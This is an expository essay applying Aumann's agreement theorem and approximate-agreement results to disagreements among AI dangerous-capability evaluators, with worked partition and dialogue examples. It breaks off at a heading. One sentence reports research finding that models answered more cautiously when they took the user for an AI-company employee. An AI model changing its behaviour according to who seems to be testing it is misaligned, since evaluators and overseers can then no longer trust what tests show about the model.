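# Disagreement among AI safety evaluators and Aumann's agreement theorem

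## What evaluators report and what Aumann's theorem says

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for abilities that could cause severe harm, as do independent research groups and government institutes. These teams often reach different conclusions about the same model and keep them after reading each other's reports. The mathematician Robert Aumann published his agreement theorem, a result in probability theory, in 1976. Under the theorem, if two people start from the same probabilities, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge between them, then those current probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know them, both know that both know them, and so on without end. Evaluators who keep disagreeing must therefore fail to meet at least one of the theorem's conditions. Which one matters, because sharing test results may end a dispute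 if one team has results the other hasn't seen, but it won't if the teams are answering different questions.

### Tests, thresholds and testers

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. In biology, evaluators may write long questions about laboratory work and compare the model's answers with those of experts. They may also run an uplift trial, in which some novices attempt a task with the model's help and others attempt it without. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and studies their risks, describes an example in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic tested its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet with uplift trials, a public set of biology questions, and a test of how far the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen.

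Developers write capability thresholds into their safety policies because no test result settles how much ability is too much. A threshold is a level of ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards or take further steps. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve developers with published policies, nine of which contained such thresholds. The most common thresholds concern help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level, and policies of this type later served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. California now requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, and to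 comply with what they publish.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a typical policy, sets two thresholds in each area of risk, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it can give novices enough "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. If a model reaches Critical, the framework requires safeguards during development as well.

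Developers' own teams have the fullest access to the models they test, while outside groups get only the access a developer grants. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with a right to publish their findings, though Anthropic would keep the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the terms fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Governments also test models. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* cites the UK's AI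 Security Institute, which reported in May 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete unaided had been doubling every few months. No agreed standard exists for what a rigorous audit involves, so each of these teams largely decides for itself which tests to run and how to interpret the results.

### Score, posterior and verdict

A report on a model may contain a score, a probability and a verdict, and readers easily take one for another.

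The score is the measured result of a test, such as the share of tasks the model completed. It depends on the model and on elicitation, which is the prompts, tools, attempts and effort that testers use to bring out what the model can do. Chance also affects the score. In *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, the security firm Irregular recommends running each evaluation several times because models perform inconsistently. It computes a success rate for each level of difficulty before drawing any conclusion about the model's capability. The tester's identity can also affect the score. According to Krywko, researchers at the nonprofit laboratory Transluce found in August 2026 that models tended to answer more cautiously when they took the user for an employee of an AI company, although the effects were small on average.

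A posterior is the probability someone assigns to an event after taking their evidence into account. Here the event is that the model has the ability the threshold describes. To get from a test score to a probability, an evaluator has to judge how likely the ability was before the test, how likely such a score would be with and without the ability, and how much the elicitation missed. A score of 80% on a set of laboratory questions therefore doesn't imply an 80% chance that the model can guide a novice through the laboratory work. Evaluators rarely publish their posteriors, and many may never write them down.

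The verdict is a yes-or-no statement about whether the model has crossed the threshold. To reach it, a team needs a posterior and a decision rule that sets how probable a crossing must be before the team declares one. If two teams both put the probability at 20%, but one declares a crossing above 10% and the other only above 50%, they will publish opposite verdicts even though they agree on the probability. Under the 50% rule, a team at 2% and a team at 45% will both report "not crossed", and readers won't be able to tell from the verdicts how far apart the teams are.

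Published verdicts seldom let a reader work out what probability the evaluators had in mind. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had determined Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, and admitted that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a coming model, based on preliminary evaluations and expert assessments. Neither announcement included a probability, and "cannot rule out" would fit a posterior of 3% or of 60%. Aumann's theorem is about posteriors, so anyone applying it to these reports has to infer them.

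### A model with five states

The theorem needs a precise account of what each party knows, and a small invented case is enough to build one. A developer's team and an outside team assess a new model. A novice who wants to make a weapon needs help with planning and help with fixing laboratory procedures that go wrong. The developer's team tests the model on laboratory work and the outside team tests it on planning, and each test detects its skill without error. It may also happen that training fails and the developer announces the failure, so that there is nothing to test. That leaves five possible states of the world:

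- State 1: the model passes both tests.
- State 2: it passes only the developer's test.
- State 3: it passes only the outside team's test.
- State 4: it fails both.
- State 5: training fails, and everyone hears of it.

An event is a set of states. The event A, "the model can help a novice make a biological weapon", is {1}, since the novice needs both kinds of help.

An information partition divides the states into groups, called cells, so that a person cannot tell apart the states within a cell. The developer's team sees only its own result, so its partition is {1,2}, {3,4}, {5}. The outside team's is {1,3}, {2,4}, {5}. Each team knows which test the other ran but not the result. If a team were also unsure which test the other ran, the list of states would have to be longer.

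A prior is the probability someone gives to an event before receiving their particular evidence. Suppose both teams give each state a prior of 1/5, so that they have a common prior. When a team receives evidence, it rules out every state outside its cell and rescales the probabilities of the rest. This is called conditioning, and in a cell C it gives A a posterior of P(A ∩ C) / P(C). The developer's team gives A a probability of (1/5) / (2/5), or 1/2, after a pass and 0 after a fail. The outside team gets the same figures from its own test.

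Now suppose the true state is 2. The developer's team has seen a pass and assigns A a probability of 1/2, while the outside team has seen a fail and assigns it 0. They differ even though both reasoned perfectly from the same prior. This is consistent with Aumann's theorem because neither team can tell what probability the other has reached.

### Mutual knowledge and common knowledge

In this model, a person knows an event when every state in their cell belongs to it. An event is mutual knowledge when everyone knows it, which is a weak condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2005) gives an example in which every student arrives at a class knowing that the instructor will be late, but it does not follow that any of them knows that the others know.

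The same gap exists between the two teams. Suppose the true state is 1, in which the model passes both tests. Both teams know the event "the model passed at least one test", or {1,2,3}, because each has seen a pass. But the developer's team does not know that the outside team knows it. The developer's team cannot exclude state 2, in which the outside team would have seen a fail and would not know that the model had passed either test.

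*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) calls an event common knowledge if both people know it, person 1 knows that person 2 knows it, person 2 knows that person 1 knows it, person 1 knows that person 2 knows that person 1 knows it, and so on without end. Nobody could check an endless list item by item, but partitions provide a finite test. The test starts with the true state and keeps adding any state that either person cannot distinguish from one already included, until there are no more to add. Starting from state 1, state 2 is added because the developer's team cannot distinguish it from state 1, and state 3 because the outside team cannot. State 4 is then added because the outside team cannot distinguish it from state 2. State 5 is never added, since both teams would recognise it at once.

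Doing this from every starting point produces a new partition, here {1,2,3,4}, {5}. It is the meet of the two original partitions, which is the finest partition that is coarser than both. Each of its cells can be built from whole cells of either person's partition, and the cells are as small as that condition allows. If M(ω) is the cell of the meet that contains the state ω, then an event E is common knowledge at ω exactly when M(ω) lies entirely inside E.

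The definition matches the endless series because each further "knows that the other knows" requires the event to hold in the states one step further along the chain, so the whole series holds only if the event contains every state the chain can reach. In state 1, "training succeeded" is common knowledge, but "the model passed at least one test" is not, because the chain reaches state 4, where it passed none.

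### The theorem and its proof

Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior and their posteriors for an event A are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal.

For the proof, let P be the shared prior, ω the true state, and M the cell of the meet that contains ω. Suppose it is common knowledge at ω that person 1's posterior for A is q₁ and person 2's is q₂. By the definition of common knowledge, person 1's posterior is then q₁ at every state in M, including those that person 1 has privately ruled out. And M is a union of separate cells C₁, …, Cₖ of person 1's partition. In each of them

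P(A ∩ Cᵢ) = q₁ × P(Cᵢ).

Adding these equations over all the cells gives

P(A ∩ M) = q₁ × P(M), and so q₁ = P(A | M).

Person 2 has different cells, but they also add up to M, so the same sum gives q₂ = P(A | M). Therefore q₁ = q₂.

The theorem requires each team's posterior to be the same number in every cell. In the five-state example the developer's team gives A a probability of 1/2 in the cell {1,2} and 0 in {3,4}, so no single q₁ exists and its posterior is not common knowledge. The event B, "the two tests gave different results", is {2,3}. Both teams give B a probability of 1/2 whether they have seen a pass or a fail. Once training has succeeded, these posteriors are common knowledge, and they equal P(B | M) = (2/5) / (4/5) = 1/2, as the theorem requires. People can therefore agree in Aumann's sense while much of their evidence stays private. Here each team still holds a result that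 the other lacks, and if they shared the two results they would know for certain whether B was true.

The same addition works for verdicts, and evaluators seldom publish anything else. Suppose it is common knowledge that both teams declare a crossing exactly when their posterior is at least some number t. If it is common knowledge that team 1 declares a crossing, then its posterior is at least t in each of its cells within M, so P(A | M) is at least t. If it is also common knowledge that team 2 declares no crossing, the same sum makes P(A | M) less than t, which is a contradiction. Teams with the same event, prior and cut-off therefore cannot hold opposite verdicts as common knowledge, even if neither ever states a probability, although teams with different cut-offs can do so indefinitely.

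### Five premises

Aumann named two conditions, the shared prior and the common knowledge. His model has others built into it, and applying the result to published reports brings in one more. Written out in full, the premises are:

1. The parties judge the same event.
2. They share a prior.
3. They update by conditioning.
4. They report their posteriors truthfully, and each believes the other.
5. They have common knowledge of each other's posteriors.

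If all five premises hold, the posteriors are equal, so if the posteriors differ, at least one premise is false. The theorem does not show which or how many premises are false, or which team, if either, has made a mistake. Equal posteriors do not show that the premises hold, because two teams with different priors and different evidence may reach the same number by luck. The theorem also applies to posteriors, not verdicts. If two teams have published only opposite verdicts, the difference may come from their decision rules, and they may not disagree about the model.

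The list omits private evidence because the theorem allows each party any amount of it. An outsider who shares the insider's prior and learns the insider's posterior should revise their own posterior even without seeing the insider's evidence, because the insider's posterior carries information about that evidence. Secrecy is the most natural explanation of a dispute between a company and an outsider, but it can sustain the disagreement only if a premise also fails, most often premise 4 or premise 5.

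Premise 1 is harder to satisfy than it looks because the companies define their thresholds differently. OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns help in creating a known threat beyond what the tools available in 2021 provided. The nearest threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns significant help in creating, obtaining and deploying a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Google DeepMind's, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, depends on additional expected harm at severe scale. A model could cross one of these thresholds and not another. Even evaluators using the same text must interpret words such as "significantly" for themselves, and Joseph Halpern and Willemien Kets have argued that this kind of ambiguity lets people with a common prior continue to disagree.

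Philosophers and economists dispute whether rational people must share a prior. Premise 3 is also difficult to meet in this field, because to condition on a test result, an evaluator needs some idea beforehand of how probable that result would be if the model had the dangerous ability and if it did not. Anthropic writes in its policy that it cannot yet give highly specific advance detail on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, and that one party's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". Teams in that position often decide what a result means after they have seen it.

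To be believed in the sense of premise 4, an evaluator needs a reputation for competence as well as honesty, because a posterior is itself a judgement, and the other party will move towards it only if they think a competent reasoner produced it. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, accepts in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside scientists will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but wants reports detailed enough that nobody has to trust the evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions. That is a sensible standard for science, but it involves a weaker kind of trust than the theorem needs. Some people doubt even the evaluators' motives. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported attacks on some outside evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is widespread.

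On premise 5, Cotra argues that publishing evidence creates common knowledge between companies, which find it socially and legally hard to share details with competitors in private. Publishing a verdict does much less to create common knowledge, because it leaves the posterior unstated. *Contra Common Knowledge*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical work on AI safety, argues that common knowledge never occurs in the real world, though it grants that philosophers still debate this. If so, premise 5 is always false, and any disagreement could be attributed to its failure.

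Results on approximate versions of the theorem weaken this objection. In 1989 Dov Monderer and Dov Samet replaced certainty with high probability at every level, so that each party thinks it very probable that the other holds a given posterior, thinks it very probable that the other thinks so, and so on. Posteriors can then differ, but only up to a limit that shrinks to zero as the required probability approaches 1. Ziv Hellman later proved a similar result for priors that are close but not identical. A slight failure of premise 2 or premise 5 therefore cannot, by itself, explain a wide gap between two teams. However, the failure may not be slight even when two people know each other's exact probabilities, because they can still be far from common knowledge, as in Aumann's own four-state example.

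## Aumann's four-state example, where each knows the other's probability

In his 1976 paper, Aumann gave an example of two people who know each other's posteriors and still differ. There are four states, a, b, c and d, each with a prior probability of 1/4. Person 1 cannot tell a from b, or c from d, so person 1's partition is {a,b}, {c,d}. Person 2 would recognise d but cannot tell the other three states apart, so person 2's partition is {a,b,c}, {d}. The event A is {a,d}, and the true state is a.

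Person 1 knows that the state is a or b. One of those two belongs to A, so person 1's posterior for A is 1/2. Person 2 knows only that the state is a, b or c. One of those three belongs to A, so person 2's posterior is 1/3.

Each person can work out the other's probability. Person 1 knows the state is a or b. In either state, person 2 cannot tell a, b and c apart and holds 1/3, so person 1 knows that person 2's probability is 1/3. Person 2 must also allow for c, where person 1 could not tell c from d. One of those two states is in A, so person 1 would still hold 1/2, and person 2 therefore knows that person 1's probability is 1/2.

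Only person 2's probability is not common knowledge. Person 1 knows it, but person 2 does not know that person 1 knows it. Person 2 cannot rule out state c, where person 1 would not know whether person 2's probability was 1/3 (if the state were c) or 1 (if it were d).

The meet confirms this, because it has a single cell containing all four states. A chain of states that one person or the other cannot tell apart runs from a through b and c to d. The proof of the theorem requires each person's posterior to be the same throughout that cell. Person 1's is 1/2 everywhere, which equals the probability of A in the whole cell. Person 2's is 1/3 in three of the states and 1 in the fourth. The average is 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2, but this does not require person 2's posterior to be 1/2 in state a.

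### What changes when they speak

Now suppose person 2 says "1/3", and each trusts the other to speak truthfully. Person 1 already knew the number, so learns nothing about the state and stays at 1/2. But person 2 would have said "1" in state d, so both can exclude d, and each knows the other has too.

This changes what person 1 would say in state c. Before the announcement, person 1 could not have told c from d and would have said "1/2". After it, person 1 would know the state was c, where A is false, and would say "0". So when person 1 repeats "1/2", person 2 can exclude c. That leaves a and b, and person 2 moves to 1/2.

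| Stage | Person 1's cells | Person 2's cells | Posteriors in state a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone speaks | {a,b}, {c,d} | {a,b,c}, {d} | 1/2 and 1/3 |
| After person 2 says "1/3" | {a,b}, {c} | {a,b,c} | 1/2 and 1/3 |
| After person 1 says "1/2" | {a,b}, {c} | {a,b}, {c} | 1/2 and 1/2 |

If person 1 had spoken first, person 2 would have learned nothing from the same "1/2", because person 1 would have said it in every state. It becomes informative only after person 2 has spoken and person 1 has had a chance to react. Person 1 also had the better evidence from the start. Anyone with both people's evidence would know that the state was a or b and would give A a probability of 1/2, as person 1 already did, so only person 2 had anything to learn. Neither of them finds out whether A is true, because they would have had the same conversation in state b, where A is false.

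Saying something that both people already know can still change a belief. Person 2's announcement gave person 1 no news about the state, but it let person 2 be sure that person 1 would know the number whatever the state was, and person 2 had to be sure of that to interpret the reply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case at a barbecue. In it, two diners have sauce on their faces, and neither can see their own. The cook announces that at least one person is messy and that he will ring a bell repeatedly until anyone who is messy has wiped their face. Both messy diners already knew that someone was messy, since each can see the other. But each thinks that their own face may be clean, in which case the other would see no sauce at all. After the announcement, a diner who saw only clean faces would wipe their own at the first ring. Nobody does, so at the second ring both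 messy diners realise that they are messy and wipe their faces. Their failure to act at the first ring has the same effect as person 1's repeated "1/2".

### A developer and an outside evaluator

The same situation can arise between a developer's team and an outside evaluator, as an invented case illustrates. A developer has two versions of a model. One can solve laboratory problems only with the help of software tools, and the other works alone. The developer's team sends one version to the evaluator without saying which, and the evaluator tests it without tools. The team knows which version it sent but has not tested whether that version can help a novice make a biological weapon. The four possibilities are equally likely:

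- a: the version needs tools and has the dangerous ability.
- b: the version needs tools and lacks the ability.
- c: the version works alone and lacks the ability.
- d: the version works alone and has the ability.

The evaluator's test finds the ability only in d. The true state is a, so the model fails the test and the evaluator puts the probability of the ability at 1/3. The team puts it at 1/2. The team knows that the model was bound to fail a test without tools, so it can work out the evaluator's 1/3 before any report appears. The evaluator knows the team's probability because the team would put it at 1/2 with either version.

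The evaluator publishes its probability of 1/3. The team reads the report and announces that its own is still 1/2. An onlooker might take this for stubbornness, but if the team had sent the version that works alone, the failed test would have shown that the model lacked the ability, and the team would have dropped to 0. The evaluator can therefore infer that the version needs tools and that the test could not have found the ability, so it returns to 1/2.

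Verdicts may conceal this information. Suppose it is common knowledge that each side declares a crossing when its posterior exceeds 40%. The evaluator declares no crossing, the team declares one, and the evaluator can again infer which version it received. It then moves to 1/2 and changes its verdict. With a cut-off of 60%, however, the team would declare no crossing at either 1/2 or 0, so the evaluator learns nothing from the team's verdict. Both sides then publish "not crossed", and the evaluator stays at 1/3 while the team stays at 1/2.

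### What a published report makes common knowledge

Anyone can read a published report, and everyone knows that others can too, but nobody can directly observe its authors' posterior. Aumann wrote that two people's posteriors become common knowledge if they tell each other the numbers and "trust each other". Without that trust, only the words are common knowledge. The barbecue example also depends on trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Common Knowledge* point out that the cook must be telling the truth, or the diners will have only a common belief.

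Readers also have to understand the words as the authors meant them. In another of the Stanford Encyclopedia's examples, a waiter spills gravy on a guest's gown and says it was his fault, which both of them already know. His admission adds to what they know about each other only if the guest understands what he means and he knows that she will. An evaluator who writes "we cannot rule out the ability" can't be sure of being understood in this way, since readers will attach different probabilities to the phrase.

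The four-state example can be used to measure how much doubt about the other person's replies hinders agreement. Suppose person 2 has said "1/3" but is not sure that person 1 would have answered "0" in state c. Person 1 may not have read the announcement, or may be repeating an official position. Let r be the probability, in person 2's view, that person 1 would have answered "0" in state c. After hearing "1/2", person 2 gives a, b and c relative weights of 1, 1 and 1 − r, which makes the posterior for A 1 / (3 − r). If r is 1, person 2 moves to 1/2. At 0.9 the posterior is about 0.48, and at 0.5 it is 0.40. If r is 0, the reply gives no information and person 2 stays at 1/3. The calculation is the same whether person 2 doubts person 1's attention or honesty.

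Timing causes a stranger difficulty, which Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses described in 1990. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2023) illustrates it with a message that takes either one or two seconds to arrive, where the receiver does not know when it was sent. After two seconds, the sender can be sure that the message has arrived. But the receiver may have only just got it, and would then have to allow that it was sent one second ago and that the sender does not yet know it has arrived. A second later, the sender can be sure that the receiver no longer has this doubt, but the receiver cannot yet be sure that the sender is sure, and so on. The endless list is never complete, so by the usual definition the message never becomes common knowledge, however small the uncertainty about timing.

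Gonczarowski and Moses avoid the problem by tying knowledge to events instead of to a single moment. Under their definition, a message is common knowledge if the sender, when sending it, knows that the receiver, when receiving it, will know that the sender, when sending it, knew its content, and so on. A note sent by carrier pigeon that takes between seven and eight hours to arrive can meet this condition. They also prove an agreement theorem for the new definition, so the delay between one team publishing a report and another reading it need not prevent agreement. However, their example assumes that the pigeon always arrives, and a team that publishes a long technical report can't be sure that the other team will read the page that states its probability.

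Even if a report makes its authors' posterior common knowledge, it may not provide everything else the theorem needs. In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, Lederman argues that the proof relies on several assumptions that the usual statement of the theorem omits, including common knowledge of which prior the parties share and common knowledge that each updates by conditioning. He has in mind scientists who have argued in print for decades and jurors who have debated a verdict at length, who still disagree although they seem to know one another's opinions as well as anyone could. Lederman constructs cases in which people disagree in this way even though they are rational and started from the same prior.

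A case of this kind needs only two more states than the four-state example. Let a, b, c, d, e and f be equally likely, and let A be {a,d,f}. Person 1's posterior for A is 1/2 in each of the cells {a,b}, {c,d} and {e,f}. Person 2's cells are {a,b,c}, where the posterior is 1/3, and {d,e,f}, where it would be 2/3 if the states were treated as equally likely. But suppose that in d, e and f person 2 uses a prior that makes e four times as likely as either d or f. Person 2's posterior is then 1/3 in that cell too. Each person's posterior is now the same in every state, so both posteriors are common knowledge, although they differ from each other.

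In the true state, a, both people use the equal prior, and each knows that the other does. But this is not common knowledge, because person 2 cannot rule out state c, where person 1 would not know which prior person 2 was using. Two evaluation teams could easily be in this position, since a report that gives a probability rarely gives the prior behind it.

Redaction complicates this further, because some people have seen the full text and others have seen only the public version.

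### How far apart people can be when common knowledge is approximate

Evaluators who read each other's reports probably have close to common knowledge of one another's views, so it is useful to know how much they can still disagree. Monderer and Samet (1989) introduced the standard measure of this closeness in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*. A person p-believes an event if they give it a probability of at least p. An event is common p-belief if both people p-believe it, both p-believe that both p-believe it, and so on without end.

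As with common knowledge, a finite test can replace the endless list. An event C is common p-belief in the true state if there is a set of states E that contains the true state and in which, at every state, each person assigns a probability of at least p to E and at least p to C.

In the four-state example, C is the event that person 1's probability is 1/2 and person 2's is 1/3, which is {a,b,c}. If E is {a,b}, then in either of its states person 1 is certain of E, person 2 assigns it probability 2/3, and both are certain of C. The posteriors are therefore common 2/3-belief, and no other choice of E gives a higher value than 2/3.

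Monderer and Samet proved that if two people share a prior and their posteriors are common p-belief, the posteriors can differ by at most 2(1 − p), or 20 percentage points when p is 0.9. Neeman (1996), in *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs*, halved the limit to 1 − p, or 10 points when p is 0.9. In the four-state example, the two limits are 2/3 and 1/3, and the posteriors differ by 1/6.

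Neeman's proof uses weighted averages. Each person's posterior for A equals the probability of A over the collection of states in which that person p-believes E. The overlap between the two collections makes up at least a share p of each. If x is the probability of A within the overlap, each posterior is at least px and at most px + (1 − p). These bounds are reached when the overlap is as small as possible and A never happens outside it, for the lower bound, or always does, for the upper. Both posteriors therefore lie in the same interval of width 1 − p. In the four-state example, the overlap is {a,b}, x is 1/2 and the interval runs from 1/3 to 2/3, so person 2's posterior equals the lower bound of 1/3.

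Neeman also gives an example that reaches this limit, so no smaller limit holds in general. For p = 0.9, the example has three states with probabilities 1/11, 9/11 and 1/11. Person 1 cannot tell the first state from the middle one, and person 2 cannot tell the middle one from the last. The event consists of the first two states. In the middle state, person 1 is certain of the event and person 2 gives it probability 9/10. These posteriors are common 0.9-belief and differ by exactly 0.1.

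The limit also works in reverse. If two teams share a prior and have posteriors of 2% and 45%, the 43-point gap means those posteriors cannot be common p-belief for any p above 0.57. For teams that have read each other's numbers and believe them, p should be well above that. A gap this large would therefore suggest that they do not share a prior, or that at least one of them does not take the other's published number as its real opinion. Pacuit and Yang (2025), in *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures*, prove a version of the result for people who can rank how plausible things are without assigning numerical probabilities, which is closer to how many evaluators write.

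The exact definition of approximate common knowledge matters. *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) compares common p-belief with a similar-sounding condition in which person 1 p-believes the event, p-believes that person 2 p-believes it, p-believes that person 2 p-believes that person 1 p-believes it, and so on, with the same for person 2. Morris shows that this condition can hold with p very close to 1 while the event is not common p-belief even for p barely above 1/2. The two differ because someone can think each of two things very likely and still think it less likely that both are true.

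Morris also shows that extra information can reduce common p-belief. In his example, two people who know nothing about the state both think an event almost certain, so it is common p-belief for a high p. Each then privately learns a little about where the true state lies in a long line of states. Near one end of the line, a person now gives the event a probability below 1/2. This doubt spreads along the line because each person has to allow for the other being one step nearer that end. The event is then not common p-belief in any state for any p of 1/2 or more.

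Approximate agreement still holds, with the same limit of 2(1 − p), because it needs only a weaker condition that John Geanakoplos introduced, called weak common p-belief. An event is weak common p-belief when it would be common p-belief if people ignored some of what they know. In the four-state example, people who ignored all their evidence would give C a probability of 3/4, so the posteriors are weak common 3/4-belief, although they are common p-belief only for p up to 2/3.

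The newest measure of closeness separates two ways in which common knowledge can fall short. Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, start, like the definition of common knowledge, with a set of states B that both people can recognise and throughout which C is true. They then relax both requirements. Each person need only have some event they can recognise that nearly matches B, with the mismatch at most a fraction δ of B's probability. And C may be false in part of B, as long as that part is at most a fraction ε of B's probability. If δ and ε are small enough that 3δ + 2ε is no more than 1, posteriors that are common knowledge in this approximate sense can differ by at most

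(2δ + ε) / (1 + δ).

With both δ and ε at 0.05, the limit is about 14 percentage points. In the four-state example, B can be the set of all four states, which both people recognise perfectly, so δ is 0. C is false only in d, which has probability 1/4, so ε is 1/4. The limit is then also 1/4, which is lower than the 1/3 from common p-belief and not far above the actual gap of 1/6.

Pawlowitsch and colleagues also consider people who know only the range in which the other's posterior lies. If the range for each posterior is common knowledge, the two ranges must overlap. Two teams with a common prior therefore cannot have common knowledge that one team's probability is between 1% and 10% and the other's is between 30% and 60%. This result suits evaluators better than a theorem about exact numbers, because they are more likely to agree on the range that a word such as "unlikely" covers than on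 a single figure.

Vague wording can also act like noise when people share their posteriors. The same paper gives a limit on the typical gap that remains between people's posteriors if they keep exchanging them through a noisy channel indefinitely. If the noise has a standard deviation of one percentage point, that gap, measured as a root mean square, is at most ten points. It can be larger after only a few exchanges.

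## What repeated announcements do to a disagreement

In the four-state example, two people took turns announcing their posteriors and ended up with the same one. Aumann closed his 1976 paper with a more familiar case, in which two people estimate the probability that a coin will land heads on its next toss. They do not know the coin's bias and share a uniform prior over it, so they initially consider every bias equally likely. Someone who then sees h heads in n tosses assigns heads a probability of (h + 1) / (n + 2) on the next toss.

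Suppose each person privately tosses the coin once. Person 1 sees heads and moves to 2/3, while person 2 sees tails and moves to 1/3. Once they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw. Both now know that the two tosses gave one head and one tail, so both move to 1/2.

Aumann then lets each person toss four times, without knowing how many tosses the other had. Person 1 sees three heads and a tail, and person 2 sees one head and three tails. The formula again gives them 2/3 and 1/3, but neither can now infer the other's tosses from the number announced, because 2/3 could come from one toss, four, seven or more. Each person may therefore give more weight to their own tosses, and it is not obvious that their estimates will converge.

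How far they move depends on how many tosses each thinks the other had. Suppose both know that each of them was equally likely to get one toss or four. Person 1 has seen mostly heads, so when person 2 says "1/3", person 1 finds a single tail a likelier explanation than three tails in four tosses, and gives it a probability of 21/29. Averaging over the two explanations, person 1 moves to 16/29, or about 0.55. Person 2 likewise moves to about 0.45. They are still about ten percentage points apart, but a second exchange closes the gap. If person 2 had seen only one tail, person 2 would have moved to about 0.52 instead, so person 1 can now tell that person 2 had four tosses. Person 2 can tell the same about person 1, and with four heads and four tails between them, both move to 1/2.

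A test report that omits its number of trials puts its readers in a similar position. A team might run a task ten times, see the model succeed twice, and then read that another team, using the same prompts and tools, saw the model succeed 75% of the time. Starting from a uniform prior over the success rate, the first team should put the probability that its next run will succeed at about 0.38 if the other team ran four trials, and about 0.74 if it ran four hundred. Without the number of trials, the first team has to guess which probability to use.

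### Why the exchange has to end

Aumann concluded from his theorem that people in this position would keep revising until their posteriors were equal. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in 1982, and restate in *Rational Dialogues* (2023), that this happens after finitely many rounds if there are finitely many states. The two people must share a prior, and each must take account of everything the other has announced.

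*Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (Aaronson, 2015), a talk for school students, explains why repeated announcements end in agreement. Each announcement lets the listener rule out every state in which the speaker would have given a different number. An informative announcement splits at least one cell of the listener's partition, and the pieces never rejoin because perfect reasoners forget nothing. With n states, neither partition can have more than n cells, so fewer than 2n announcements can be informative. Eventually neither person can split the other's cells by announcing a posterior. Each posterior is then the same throughout the relevant cell of the meet, so both posteriors are common knowledge and, by Aumann's theorem, equal.

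### Many rounds without movement

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also showed that two people can repeat their differing estimates for any number of rounds and then agree. They build such cases backwards, starting with a situation in which both people would agree and adding states that each announcement will exclude, with probabilities chosen so that the announcements don't change.

An example in *Rational Dialogues* uses a five-by-five grid. Person 1 learns the row and person 2 learns the column, and they discuss whether an event A is true. The numbers below are relative weights under the shared prior, scaled up to whole numbers, and empty boxes mark impossible combinations.

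| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 27 true, 9 false | | | | |
| Row 2 | | 27 true | 9 false | | |
| Row 3 | 72 false | 216 true | | | |
| Row 4 | | | 3 true | | 1 false |
| Row 5 | | 729 false | | 2,187 true | |

The true state is in row 1, column 1. The conversation goes as follows:

1. Person 1 says "3/4". Every row gives 3/4, so person 2 learns nothing.
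2. Person 2 says "1/4". In column 4 person 2 would have said "1", and in column 5 "0", so both people can exclude those columns.
3. Person 1 says "3/4" again. Without columns 4 and 5, person 1 would have said "1" in row 4 and "0" in row 5, so those rows go too.
4. Person 2 says "1/4" again, which excludes columns 2 and 3 for the same reason.
5. Person 1 says "3/4" a third time. This excludes row 3, where only the 72 false remains.
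6. Only the top left box is left, and person 2 says "3/4".

Person 2 was learning from the repetitions, though the transcript would look like two people ignoring each other until one gave in. Person 1 had nothing to learn because row 1 contains only one possible box. Adding more rows and columns in the same way makes the stalemate longer.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove in their 2023 paper that almost any finite series of announcements could come from two perfect reasoners with a common prior. The one exception is that if one person announces a probability of 0 or 1, the other must agree at once, since a perfect reasoner who is certain has in effect claimed a proof. If a developer announced it was certain its model lacked an ability, and an outside team read this and answered "5%", that one exchange would show that a premise had failed.

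Short of such a claim, a transcript has to be endless before it can rule out a common prior. Di Tillio, Lehrer and Samet (2021), in *Monologues, Dialogues, and Common Priors*, work out what an endless transcript must look like. Suppose someone listens to just one of the two speakers at each stage, switching between them at will. If the speakers share a prior, the numbers this listener hears should look like the opinions of a single person who is learning, and the proportional changes in them should add up to a finite total. If one person says "2/3" for ever and the other "1/3", a listener who keeps switching hears changes that add up to infinity, so the two cannot share a prior. (Strictly, the test leaves aside conversations to which the prior gives a probability of zero.)

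Two evaluation teams that have held their positions through several rounds of reports could therefore be partway through a rational exchange, but this possibility alone does not make it a good explanation. In the table, the box where the long stalemate ends in agreement at 3/4 has a weight of 36 out of 3,280, or about 1%.

### How many messages approximate agreement needs

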